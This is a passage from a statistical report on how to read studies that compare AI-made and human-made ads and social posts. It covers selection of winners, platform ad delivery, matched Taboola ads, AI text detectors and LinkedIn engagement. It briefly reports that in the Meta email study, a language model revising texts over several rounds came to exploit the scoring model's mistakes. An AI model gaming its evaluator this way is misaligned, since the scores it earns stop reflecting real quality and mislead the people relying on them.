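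Hartmann and colleagues also compared the seven models with freelancers, whose work was weak for another reason. Three freelancers made four Red Bull images from written briefs, at $100 each. One drew a lime-flavoured can where the brief asked for mint, and another delivered an illustration instead of a photorealistic selfie. A client would normally send such work back, but the researchers allowed neither the freelancers nor the models any revisions. DALL-E 3 scored significantly higher than the freelancers on five of ten measures and slightly higher on the rest, while the two open-source models did worse than the freelancers on almost every measure.

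### The tests that reach the public

Selection also affects which studies get published. Striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones, a tendency called publication bias. Suppose that AI and human ads do equally well, with a click-through rate of 1%, and that 200 companies each test one against the other with 10,000 people per ad. By luck, about five companies will find the AI ad significantly ahead, with about 33% more clicks on average. If only those five issue press releases, people who follow the news will see only evidence that AI ads get about a third more clicks.

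We can't work out the size of this bias because nobody knows how many tests of AI media have gone unpublished. It could also favour human-made media. Another five of the 200 companies would have results showing that human work won, and "Human creativity still wins" is also a good headline.

Companies that sell AI tools have more control over the result, because they can choose the model, the human work, the measure and the dates. In *AI ads that work*, the advertising platform Realize promotes a Columbia study of more than 300,000 ads and 500 million impressions. The study's AI ads came from Realize's own ad maker, though Realize describes their performance in the controlled comparison as only "on par" with that of human ads. Data of this kind also includes only the AI images that advertisers chose to run.

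Two AI conditions in the same study can give different results. NYU Stern summarises experiments that compared ads made by human experts, expert-made ads modified by AI, and ads made by AI from scratch. The ads made from scratch did best, with up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads, so a company that sells AI editing tools couldn't fairly cite that figure for its product.

### The case for counting the picked winner

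Some marketers would object to testing a random AI image, because serious users of AI make many drafts, throw most of them away and test the rest. The low price of a draft is one of the main advantages of AI, so a comparison that ignores it understates what AI does for an advertiser. Hartmann and colleagues calculate that the $9 for one stock photo would buy 225 DALL-E 3 images, and they think AI suits the usual practice of running several ads and moving the budget to the best ones.

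The strongest evidence for this view comes from *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), by Lee, Samson and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. They started with ten promotional emails by human writers. An unnamed off-the-shelf language model wrote new versions, a second model trained on past A/B tests ranked them, and the language model used the rankings to revise them. After a human review, 40 AI versions and the ten originals went to 5.1 million people. The best AI email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions. In two smaller tests, the best AI message beat the best human one by 46.7% (ten AI push notifications against three human ones) and 36.2% (25 AI emails against seven human ones).

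In each test the AI side had more entries. If the AI and human emails both had the mean and spread of the designer's ads above, the best of 40 would still beat the best of ten by about 17%. The number of entries may therefore explain a good part of the 45%, but probably not all of it. Chance variation in the measurements matters less. If the three batches of recipients were equal in size, each email in the first batch went to about 34,000 people, enough to keep that variation small.

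The average result was much less impressive, with only 22 of the 50 emails beating the average human email. At least two of the 22 were human, so at most 20 of the 40 AI versions beat it. A company that sent one AI version at random would have had at most an even chance of beating the average human email. The model worked from human emails, so its versions are also closer to AI-assisted work than to AI-generated work.

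Making drafts is cheap but finding the good ones is not. The second model's favourite email finished 43rd of 50, and the email that won was only 19th in its ranking. Three of its top ten beat the human average, a lower rate than for the 50 emails as a whole. A weak judge can be included in the best-of-many formula by multiplying the gain by *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true rates:

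mean + *ρ* × *e* × standard deviation.

With *ρ* at 0.3, choosing from 20 of the designer's ads gives 0.82%, no better than a perfect choice from two.

More rounds of revision don't solve the problem, because the language model starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a separate trial on ad texts, Lee and colleagues had an independent model score the texts after each round. The average gain over the first drafts fell from 0.36 after one round to 0.22 after two and 0.16 after three, so they used only one round.

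A live test is a better way to choose among images, but it costs more. Hartmann and colleagues spent about $50 to show each ad some 19,000 times. At that price, testing the 225 images that $9 buys would cost $11,250. Unlike a local bakery, a company with millions of email recipients can afford to look for the best of 40.

A comparison of two ways of working should include selection, as long as both sides get to select. Selection of human work is easy to overlook. For example, the expert who chose Hartmann and colleagues' stock photo picked one image by a photographer who offers more than 4,500. A fair test would give each side the same total budget for making, choosing and testing, then compare what each side would publish.

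### Reporting the average and the winner

A report should give both the average and the picked winner's rate, since they serve different purposes. Predicting what happens when a feed fills up with AI clips requires the average, because most of those clips will have gone through little selection. An advertiser who will run only one ad needs the winner's rate, measured on people who played no part in choosing it.

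The earlier invented example, with 20 AI images and two ads by a designer, would look like this if each ad had 4,000 impressions in the first test.

| | AI images | Designer's ads |
|---|---|---|
| Number made and tested | 20 | 2 |
| Average CTR of all of them | 0.55% | 0.65% |
| CTR of the best, in the test that picked it | 1.13% | 0.82% |
| Expected CTR of the best, on new people | 1.03% | 0.80% |

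The designer wins on the second row, and the AI tool wins on the last two. A company selling the tool would be tempted to publish only the third row, where the tool's lead is largest. The first row is the one most often missing from press releases, and without it a reader can't tell how much of the lead came from having more tries.

The report should also name the model and its release date, and say who the human makers were, what they were paid, and who discarded items and why. One sentence would have been enough for the stock-photo test: seven AI ads made with models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged the same CTR as one $9 photo, and the best of them, which nobody retested, had a CTR about 50% higher.

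## Running a live test with advertisements

A company comparing AI ads with human-made ads can randomly assign each person a version if it can contact people directly. Otherwise, it usually gives both versions to an ad platform such as Meta or Google, which splits the traffic. A researcher can also match AI ads with human-made ads from the same campaign after they have run. Each step away from direct assignment reduces control over who sees which ad but usually increases the test's scale. The main studies below covered 21,328 people by direct assignment, 105,999 impressions on Google, and about 370 million impressions by matching.

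### Sending each person a version

Kapoor and Kumar (2025, *Frontiers*) worked with an Indian online retailer that sells eco-friendly products. The retailer's 21,328 participating customers were randomly assigned to three groups, and a marketing company sent them ads over WhatsApp. One group got a personalised video in which an AI avatar of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and suggested a product based on their purchase history. Another group got a personalised image with text, the usual format for WhatsApp marketing. Everyone in the third group got the same generic video.

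In *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that the AI videos had a CTR 9.4 percentage points higher than the images and 6.5 points higher than the generic video. In a later article from the same institute, *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino gives the first gap as "9.4% higher". If the images had a CTR of 10%, a gain of 9.4 points would raise it to 19.4%, but a gain of 9.4% would raise it to only 10.9%. The abstract by Kapoor and Kumar also gives the gains in percentage points, so the gaps are absolute. The relative gain depends on the baseline CTR, which MIT's summary omits. It would be 94% on a baseline of 10% but 19% on a baseline of 50%.

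The margin of error is small whatever the baseline was, because *p*(1 − *p*) in the confidence-interval formula can never exceed 0.25. If the three groups were equal, with about 7,109 people each, the margin on a difference between two of them is at most 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 7,109), or 1.6 percentage points. At the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the AI videos still lead the images by 7.8 points and the generic video by 4.9.

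The cause of the lead is less clear. Unlike the generic video, the AI videos were both personalised and AI-made, and they differed from the images in being videos. The generic video beat the images by 2.9 points, so nearly a third of the AI videos' lead over images may come from the format. A cleaner test would have added a group that received personalised videos recorded by a person. Kapoor and Kumar estimate that such videos cost about $120 each with a celebrity, against about $13 for AI versions in a batch of 10,000, so a group of 7,109 people would have cost about $850,000. The experiment is good evidence that AI makes effective ads of this kind affordable, but it can't show that people prefer AI videos to equally personalised human ones.

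The ads were also more AI-assisted than AI-generated. The marketing team controlled the messages, and the avatar was based on 10 to 15 minutes of footage of the real ambassador. The tool was a proprietary text-to-video system, probably from 2023 or earlier, since the paper's manuscript number dates from 2023. Each customer got only one ad, so novelty may explain some of the clicks.

### How a platform divides the audience

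Most advertisers don't have the phone numbers of the people they want to reach, so they use a platform's own A/B testing tool. Meta's tool randomly makes each person eligible for either ad A or ad B. Whenever an eligible person opens Facebook or Instagram, an auction ranks the ads competing for the slot by combining each advertiser's bid with Meta's prediction of how that person will respond to the ad. Someone eligible for ad A sees it only if it wins the auction.

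People are therefore randomly assigned to the group that could see each ad, but a prediction model chooses which of them do see it. If the model predicts that gardeners will like ad A and cyclists will like ad B, the two ads reach different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery. It mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the targeting, which can make the less effective ad look better, as in this invented test of two pictures for a running shoe.

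| | Runners who saw it | Runners' CTR | Others who saw it | Others' CTR | Overall CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI picture | 6,000 | 1.8% | 4,000 | 0.4% | 1.24% |
| Human photo | 2,000 | 2.0% | 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.80% |

The AI picture wins by 55%, even though both runners and non-runners click on the photo more often. If each picture had been shown to 4,000 runners and 6,000 others, the photo would have won, 1.10% to 0.96%. An analyst who knew which people were runners could make that correction, but platforms report results only for broad groups such as age and gender, and the platforms' models use far more information than that.

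*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a Facebook test in which recruitment ads for the City of Detroit reached different audiences despite having the same targeting. The ads targeted everyone aged 18 to 40 near the city, with no preference for men or women. Ads for a domestic violence officer job, which pictured mostly women, went to an audience that was 52.2% female. Ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground went to one that was 47.4% female. The gap is modest, but gender was one of the few traits that Facebook reported, and the audiences may have differed more on traits it didn't report.

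In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger sample of 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta in spring 2025. For each test, they compared the audiences on basic traits, such as age and phone type, and on the 72 numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarise a user. About 25% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which benefits if advertisers trust its tools, but only people with access to those 72 numbers could have run the check.

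Meta also offers lift tests, which compare people who see an ad with similar people who don't. Meta runs the auction for both groups and withholds the ad from one at the last moment, so both groups are selected the same way. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in 3,204 such tests. But a lift test compares an ad with no ad. Braun and Schwartz point out that running separate tests for an AI ad and a human ad doesn't allow a fair comparison between them, because each result applies only to the audience that the platform chose for that ad.

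Researchers disagree about whether advertisers can prevent divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz say they can't, because predicted relevance is built into every auction, but Burtch and colleagues say careful settings can nearly remove it. Burtch and colleagues kept only tests whose versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bids. They still found significant differences in 32% of comparisons where the campaign's goal was an action such as a purchase, and in 18% where the goal was only awareness. For awareness campaigns, the share fell to about 5% when they also required each version to be a single still image that people saw about once.

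Only three of the 181,890 tests met all of these conditions, and a search of two further years found 17 more. These settings may well work, but almost nobody uses them. If a published comparison of AI and human ads doesn't describe such settings, it probably didn't use them.

Comparing an AI image with a human-made one this way involves asking the platform to maximize reach instead of clicks, fixing the placement by hand, showing each person only one ad once, and keeping everything except the picture the same. Burtch and colleagues also advise people outside the platform to compare the audiences' age and gender afterwards, and to distrust the test if any difference has a *t*-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) above 1.5. With 10,000 people per ad, a gap of about 1.1 percentage points in the share of women is enough to fail this check. Passing it doesn't guarantee that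 the audiences match on other traits.

Many advertisers don't need to separate a picture's appeal from the effect of the audience the platform chooses for it. A shop that will run its ads on Instagram wants to know which one gets more clicks there, and it benefits from extra clicks even if the AI picture got them because Meta's system found it a better audience. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to draw a general conclusion, such as that people find AI images more appealing, or who plans to reuse the winning picture on a poster.

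Researchers often draw the general conclusion anyway. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (Cornil, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools and found that most wrongly described their tests as randomised experiments. The DALL-E 3 picture beat a stock photo by about 50% in a Meta test, so some of its lead could come from differences between the people Meta showed each image to.

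### Human experts against AI on Google

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose ran ads for beauty products on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps. They made the AI versions with latent diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. NYU Stern reports that the ads AI made from scratch got "up to 19%" more clicks. According to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), expert-made ads that AI had modified did no better than the originals.

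*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, reports on a campaign with ten versions, 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks. Ads made by human experts had a click-through rate of 3.73%, compared with 4.44% for fully AI-made ads.

If the ten versions shared the impressions equally, each had about 10,600. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from 0.18 to 1.24 points, a relative AI lead of 4% to 36%. With fewer than about 6,000 impressions per version, the interval would include zero. The true uncertainty is larger because the same person often sees an ad several times on a display network.

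The 19% gain may also include the effect of new packaging. In some versions AI redesigned the product's packaging too, and Dataïads reports that this added about 15% more clicks on top of the gain from AI-made ads. If the 19% excluded that effect, the combined gain would be about 37%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's "up to 19%". If the 19% includes it, AI ads showing the ordinary package would lead by only about 3.5%, too little for a test of this size to distinguish from no difference.

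The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reproduces the shampoo ads, showing one human original beside five AI-modified versions and four new AI images. If these were all the ads tested, the test included very little human work, like the Instagram comparison with a single designer. Google's auction also influenced who saw each version, so divergent delivery could account for some of the gap in either direction.

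The researchers attribute the modified ads' poor performance to a constraint: an AI system that replaces a background or a face has to keep the original layout. In their laboratory study, people found the results less realistic. That explanation is plausible, but the editing tools could also be at fault. A system that better matched the original photo's light and shadows might produce edits that nobody finds odd, and the constraint would then matter less.

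A test on X also found no gain from AI assistance. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by pairs of people with ads made by a person working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Over 20 days the ads drew 4,932,373 impressions and 7,546 clicks. The odds of a click were about 1% lower for the ads made with AI, a difference that chance could easily produce, and people who opened an ad's page spent about as long there either way.

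### Matching ads after the fact

The test on Google covered only beauty products. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and two colleagues, 2025) compares ads across many kinds of product, using records from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. This is the Columbia study that Realize, Taboola's advertising platform, promotes. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2, a model from November 2022, and captions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The records run from June to mid-August 2023 and cover 305,121 ads, 16.4 billion impressions and 116 million clicks.

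Comparing all the AI images with all the human ones would introduce selection effects. Only 6.25% of advertisers had tried the tool by the end of the period, and they may have sold different things from the rest or used AI only for certain campaigns. The researchers therefore looked for "sibling" ads, which shared an advertiser, campaign, landing page and starting day. They kept only groups of siblings with at least one AI image and at least one human image.

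Advertisers also tend to leave successful ads running and stop the others, so a long-running ad has more days in the data partly because it did well. To remove that bias, the researchers cut off each group's data on the day the first of its ads stopped. The final dataset had 4,633 ads in 1,186 groups, from 202 advertisers.

Together, the AI images in these groups got 885,434 clicks from 117.0 million impressions, a CTR of 0.76%. The human images got 1,639,340 clicks from 252.5 million impressions, a CTR of 0.65%. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap, which looks like a 17% advantage for AI.

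The AI images' overall lead comes from adding together campaigns with very different click rates. *AI in disguise*, a slide deck by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, shows four pairs of sibling ads. Their click-through rates run from 0.46% to 1.98%, a fourfold difference, but within any one pair the better ad leads by 20% at most. What an ad offers seems to matter much more than who made its picture. If AI images get more of their impressions in campaigns that draw many clicks anyway, their overall click rate will look good even when they do slightly worse than their siblings.

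Two invented campaigns reproduce the published totals. The popular one sells cheap gazebos and the other sells accounting software. In both, the AI image gets 7% fewer clicks per impression than the human-made one.

| | Gazebo impressions | Gazebo CTR | Software impressions | Software CTR | Overall CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI images | 700,000 | 0.93% | 300,000 | 0.372% | 0.76% |
| Human images | 420,000 | 1.00% | 580,000 | 0.40% | 0.65% |

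The arithmetic is the same as in the running-shoe example, with campaigns in place of audiences. The difference is that the researchers know which campaign each ad belonged to, so they can correct for it. They fitted the model

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *g* + *d* + *b* × (AI image) + *c* × (AI caption),

where *p* is an ad's CTR on a given day. The term *g* takes a separate value for each group of siblings, and *d* takes one for each calendar date. A popular campaign gets a high *g*, so its popularity no longer counts in favour of whichever kind of image it used most. The coefficient *b* then measures how AI images did against their own siblings.

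The estimate of *b* is −0.073, with a standard error of 0.069. At rates this low, that means about 7% fewer clicks for AI images, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. When the researchers added controls for the price of the impressions and for features of the text and images, the estimate was −0.040, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The 17% lead does not appear in either estimate and lies outside both intervals.

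BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* describes AI-generated and human-made ads as statistically equivalent, which slightly overstates the evidence. The data rule out a large advantage for AI ads, but the first estimate is still consistent with their click-through rate being 10% or 15% lower.

Matching also leaves the platform's targeting in place. Exner and colleagues argue that this matters less on Taboola, which has less information about its users than Meta does, and that AI and human images got similar exposure. But they estimate that AI images got about 27% fewer impressions per day than human ones, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). A better argument is that the results held in an analysis of only the first few days of each campaign, before the system had learned much about the ads.

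Some "human" images may also have come from other AI tools, since advertisers could upload pictures from anywhere. Taboola's staff told the researchers this was rare.

Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more than average from AI images. Advertisers who buy cheap clicks to show the visitors more expensive ads did worse with AI images, perhaps because they had already spent years tuning their own pictures. For campaigns aimed at sales, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human-made images in the share of clickers who went on to buy.

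### Images that look AI-made

Exner and colleagues then asked whether an AI image does better when people take it for a human one. Taboola didn't label any of the ads, so viewers could judge only from the picture. The researchers showed each of 1,751 images to five paid raters, who placed it on a five-step scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". They converted the answers to a score from 0 to 1 for perceived artificiality, which is how AI-made an image looks to people, whether or not it is. AI images averaged 0.49 and human ones 0.38. About a quarter of the human images looked AI-made to the raters, and nearly half of the AI images looked human-made.

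Adding the score to the model changes the picture. For an image with a score of 0, the AI coefficient is +0.287, and it falls by 0.518 for each full unit of artificiality. The AI advantage at a score *a* is therefore

0.287 − 0.518 × *a*,

which reaches zero at *a* = 0.287 / 0.518, or about 0.55.

| Perceived artificiality | Clicks for an AI image, against a human image with the same score |
|---|---|
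| 0 | 33% more |
| 0.25 | 17% more |
| 0.5 | 3% more |
| 0.55 | equal |
| 0.75 | 10% fewer |
| 1 | 21% fewer |

The table compares an AI image with a human image that looks equally artificial, a comparison advertisers are unlikely to care about. The model also estimates that human images get fewer clicks as they look more AI-made, though that effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Against a human image with the average human score, the AI advantage would end at a slightly lower score, about 0.51. The average AI image scores 0.49, almost exactly at that point, which is consistent with the lack of any overall gap. Both coefficients have standard errors about a third of their size, so the true crossing point could be some way from either estimate.

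According to the title of the slides, AI ads outperform human ones if they don't look like AI. That is a fair description of the data, but the researchers didn't randomly assign which ads looked artificial. A picture that looks AI-made may also have a distorted hand, a cluttered background or garbled lettering, and people may ignore it for those reasons without wondering who made it. The researchers controlled for many visual features, including rated quality and realism, but a regression can only adjust for flaws they measured. Their raters were also looking for signs of AI in each picture, which few people do when they see a banner beside a news story.

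An advertiser might act on the finding by keeping only the AI images that a panel scores below 0.3. This should work whether viewers click less because they suspect AI or because the pictures are bad, since the panel would also reject the bad ones. Only the suspicion explanation predicts fewer clicks for a flawless image in a style that people associate with AI, so a randomised test of such images could show which explanation is right.

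Raters' ideas of what AI images look like were only partly accurate. Strong, warm colours made an image seem AI-made, and AI images did have more of them. Lettering also made an image seem AI-made, although the 2023 tool produced less of it than people did. Large faces made an image seem human-made, although the tool produced them at least as often as human advertisers did.

The list of telltale features has changed since. The January 2025 text reports that people were more likely to think an image was human-made if it was more aesthetic, but Netzer (2026), in *AI in Disguise*, says aesthetics tend to signal AI. The slides add six measurements of image structure to the analysis, and new variables can flip the sign of an old one, so the statistics may have changed more than the audience. Either way, an advertiser shouldn't base a style guide on this finding. The main results have been steadier.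 The slides still show AI images doing about as well as human ones overall, and better when they don't look like AI. Exner and colleagues' December 2025 version has a new subtitle that calls the study a quasi-experimental analysis.

All of the clicks come from summer 2023, when the tool ran on a model released months earlier. To see whether newer models would change the result, Exner and colleagues regenerated the images in 48 of the AI ads with Stable Diffusion 3 (February 2024) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (October 2024). The new images looked slightly less artificial than the old ones, but scores still ranged from about 0.28 to 0.76, with averages close to 0.5, where the formula gives AI images almost no advantage.

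The researchers didn't run the regenerated images as ads, so the prediction of no advantage depends on the 2023 formula still holding. Image generators have changed again since October 2024. If the formula holds, a model whose pictures averaged 0.25 would get about 17% more clicks than equally natural-looking human images. It might not hold, because people who have seen more AI images may judge them differently, and advertisers who can all make natural-looking pictures for free will be competing for the same clicks.

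## Comparing posts already published on social media

Exner and colleagues used Taboola's records to identify the images its AI tool had made. Most social media posts have no such record, and platforms don't show them to readers at random. Researchers instead collect published posts, estimate which ones involved AI, and compare their engagement. The method is cheap and can cover a million posts. Its weakness is that a difference in engagement may come from when people chose to use AI, or from who the platform showed the posts to, rather than from the AI itself.

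### Identifying the AI posts

The easiest approach is to compare posts labelled as AI with all others, but this would count many AI posts as human-made because they have no label. In a 2025 audit, AI Forensics, which investigates platforms, found labels on only about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery, and on three of 13 such posts (23%) on Instagram.

Buffer, whose software schedules social media posts, used its own records to identify the posts its customers had written with its AI assistant. In a set of 1.2 million posts, it found 15,000 users who had published both with and without the assistant, and calculated each user's median engagement rate for both kinds of post. This avoids guessing which posts used its assistant, but a post that someone wrote in ChatGPT and pasted into Buffer still counts as non-AI. Buffer also sells the assistant, so it has a commercial interest in the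 result.

Researchers without labels or records need an AI detector. Wu and colleagues used EditLens (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) in their study of LinkedIn posts. Its training data began with human texts written before 2022, such as reviews, news stories and Reddit fiction. Three 2025 models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a counterpart to each text or edited the original, following instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". The EditLens team measured how much each edited version differed from its original, then trained a language model to predict that difference from the edited version alone.

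AI editing leaves traces in text that make it possible to compare posts already published on social media. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" is about 21 times as common.

EditLens gives the probability that a text belongs to each of four classes, from human-written (0) to AI-generated (3). The AI score is the average class divided by three:

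score = (*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃) / 3.

A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the detector gives a high probability to moderate AI editing, or that it gives equal probabilities to "entirely human" and "entirely AI".

In its makers' tests, EditLens separated human texts from those with any AI involvement with 94.0% accuracy, and sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. It did somewhat worse on emails and on text from an AI model that was not represented in its training data, which had no emails either. LinkedIn posts were also not in that data, and some are shorter than any of the training texts. The accuracy figures come from a version with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while Wu and colleagues used one with 3 billion.

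They checked that version on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT, and it put about half of them in its two middle classes. The old posts averaged 0.390, compared with 0.504 for posts from 2025 and 2026.

The detector also put 6.56% of the old posts in its top class, AI-generated, compared with 23.16% of the recent ones. If it mislabels the same share of today's human posts and catches every AI-generated one, the true AI-generated share *x* satisfies *x* + 0.0656 × (1 − *x*) = 0.2316, so *x* is about 18%. Nearly a quarter of the recent posts in the top class would then be human-made.

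### What detector errors do to a gap

Suppose half of all posts are AI-generated, AI posts get 120 reactions each and human posts get 100, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. The posts it flags as AI will average 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118 reactions, and the others will average 102. The measured gap is then 16 reactions, 80% of the true gap of 20.

In general, the fraction of the gap that survives is

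(share of flagged posts that are AI) + (share of unflagged posts that are human) − 1.

When AI posts are rare, most flagged posts may be human, and the measured gap nearly disappears. The last column of the table uses error rates from *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) for a newer detector, which wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

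| True share of AI posts | Gap that survives, detector 90% right | Gap that survives, Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.6% |

LinkedIn is near the top of the table. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an estimate by Pangram, which makes both detectors, that 41% of long LinkedIn posts show signs of AI. At that share, a study using a detector that is right 90% of the time would measure 79% of the true gap in attention between AI-generated and human-made posts.

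This arithmetic assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to a post's popularity. If they are related, the mistakes can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of AI and human posts, and both kinds average 105 reactions. A tenth of the human posts are unusually polished and get 150 reactions, while the rest get 100. If the detector mistakes exactly those polished posts for AI, and also misses a random tenth of the AI posts, the flagged posts will average 109.5 reactions and the others 100.5, so AI posts will appear to get 9% more reactions.

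### Across authors and within one author

The simplest analysis compares posts with high AI scores to posts with low ones, but the writers of the two groups differ in many ways. Wu and colleagues ranked authors by the average AI score of their posts and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The heavy AI users wrote longer posts (173 words against 144), included links less often (12.3% of posts against 33.2%) and wrote less about politics.

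The detector, EditLens, may also score Portuguese posts higher than English ones because it was trained on English texts. Authors in Brazil averaged 0.589 and authors in the United States 0.492, but the English posts of Brazilian authors averaged only 0.483. The gap between the two countries may therefore reflect language rather than greater use of AI in Brazil.

A within-author comparison avoids most of these problems by comparing each post only with other posts by the same person. In simplified form, the model is

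log(1 + *y*) = *b* × (AI score) + *a* + *m* + *d*,

where *y* is a post's reactions plus comments. The term *a* does for each author what *g* did for each group of sibling ads on Taboola, so an author's fame, profession and usual language no longer count for or against AI. The terms *m* and *d* do the same for the month and the day of the week. The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating the result: the median post got 76 reactions and comments, but the top 1% got at least 5,074.

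The result is positive or negative depending on the comparison. Each row below shows how much more or less engagement the model predicts for a post that scores 1 than for one that scores 0.

| Posts compared | Held constant | Difference in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| All authors' | Nothing | 12% less |
| All authors' | Followers and date | 9% more |
| All authors' | Followers, date, topic, length, links and other features | 23% less |
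| Same author's | Followers and date | 16% more |
| Same author's | Followers, date, topic, length, links and other features | 0.5% more |

The estimates in the first three rows are hard to trust because adding controls changes them so much and because follower counts were missing for about 63% of posts. The estimate in the last row is indistinguishable from zero.

### The LinkedIn result

Wu and colleagues began with 1.4 million public posts from a commercial database and kept the 995,629 that had at least 50 words. These came from 420,288 authors and appeared between 1 June 2025 and 26 February 2026. Most of those authors had only one post, so they couldn't be used to compare posts by the same author. After removing duplicates, the team had 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors with at least two posts each.

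Among posts by the same author, one that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more engagement (95% interval about 1.3% to 1.8%) and 1.9% more comments. The middle half of all posts scored between 0.414 and 0.594, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top would add about 2.8% to engagement, or two reactions on a typical post. The association is statistically clear, but few authors would notice such a small difference.

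Random detector errors have probably shrunk the estimate. They shrink it more within authors than across them, because comparing posts by the same author removes the lasting differences between authors but keeps all the noise. Suppose lasting differences between authors, real differences among one author's posts, and detector noise each account for a third of the variation in scores. A comparison across authors would then measure about two-thirds of the true effect, because two-thirds of the variation is real, while a comparison within authors would measure half of it, because only half of the remaining variation is real.

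The sampling method may also affect the results. After drawing a random sample of posts, the researchers added posts that the sampled authors had recently published, commented on or reacted to. This method is less likely to pick up posts that nobody responded to, and only 1.2% of the final sample had no reactions or comments. If AI posts are more likely than human ones to get no response, the study would miss some of those failures.

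A within-author comparison also can't account for how authors decide when to use AI. Suppose a consultant's important posts, such as the launch of her own firm, get 200 reactions and her routine posts get 50, whether or not she uses AI. She uses it for three of her four important posts and two of her 16 routine ones. Her AI posts average 140 reactions and the others 60, so AI seems to more than double her engagement even though it has no effect. The comparison would instead understate AI's effect for an author who uses it for routine posts and writes the important ones by hand.

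The old LinkedIn posts could help test for some of this. If a 2015 post that the detector rated as likely AI-generated also got more attention than its author's other posts, the cause would have to be a style that the detector associates with AI, because the author couldn't have used ChatGPT.

### Length and links

Compared with the same author's other posts, a post that scored 0.1 higher was 3.0% longer and 11.9% less likely to contain a link. Posts twice as long got about 24% more engagement, and posts with links got 17% less. Wu and colleagues therefore asked how much of the association between AI score and engagement could be explained by ten such features: length, links, hashtags, emoji, bulleted lines, sentiment, a closing question, and requests to comment, share or follow.

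For each feature, they multiplied its association with the score by its association with engagement. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a rise of 0.291 in the logarithm of a post's word count, and each unit of that logarithm was associated with a rise of 0.31 in log engagement. The product, about 0.091, is 59.9% of the total association of 0.152. Links accounted for another 34.0%, and requests and closing questions for 4.8%. Formatting and sentiment worked slightly in the opposite direction, which brought the total for all ten features to 92.4%. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero, though for comments the features explained only 72.4%.

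How to read the 92.4% depends on whether length is a confounder or one of the ways AI use affects engagement. A confounder influences both AI use and engagement, which creates a link between them. For example, an author with a long story may be more likely both to ask a chatbot for help and to interest readers. In that case, the analyst should hold length constant. But if the chatbot turned a short draft into a long post, and the extra length drew the engagement, holding length constant would remove part of AI's effect.

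Length is probably partly a confounder and partly an effect of AI use. Chatbots make it easy to write more, and authors whose detector scores rose over time also wrote longer posts. The detector doesn't seem to have learned to treat long texts as AI, since the AI-generated texts it trained on were slightly shorter than the human ones. Links look more like a confounder, because people usually choose an article to share before deciding whether to use AI to introduce it. If links are a confounder and length is an effect of AI, the right estimate holds only links constant, which gives about 1.0% more engagement per 0.1 increase in detector score instead of 1.5%.

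For a LinkedIn author deciding whether to use AI, the extra length counts as part of the effect, since it comes with the tool. Among posts of the same length, this study found almost no difference between AI and human prose in how well they held people's attention. An experiment could separate the effect of AI prose from the effect of length by giving randomly chosen authors an AI tool that rewrites their drafts without making them longer.

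### Authors who changed their AI use

Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors who had at least four posts. They split each author's posting period in half and compared the halves, after correcting for weeks when engagement was unusually high or low.

| Change from first half to second | AI score rose by 0.1 or more | AI score changed by less than 0.02 | AI score fell by 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
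| Number of authors | 6,616 | 9,460 | 6,314 |
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

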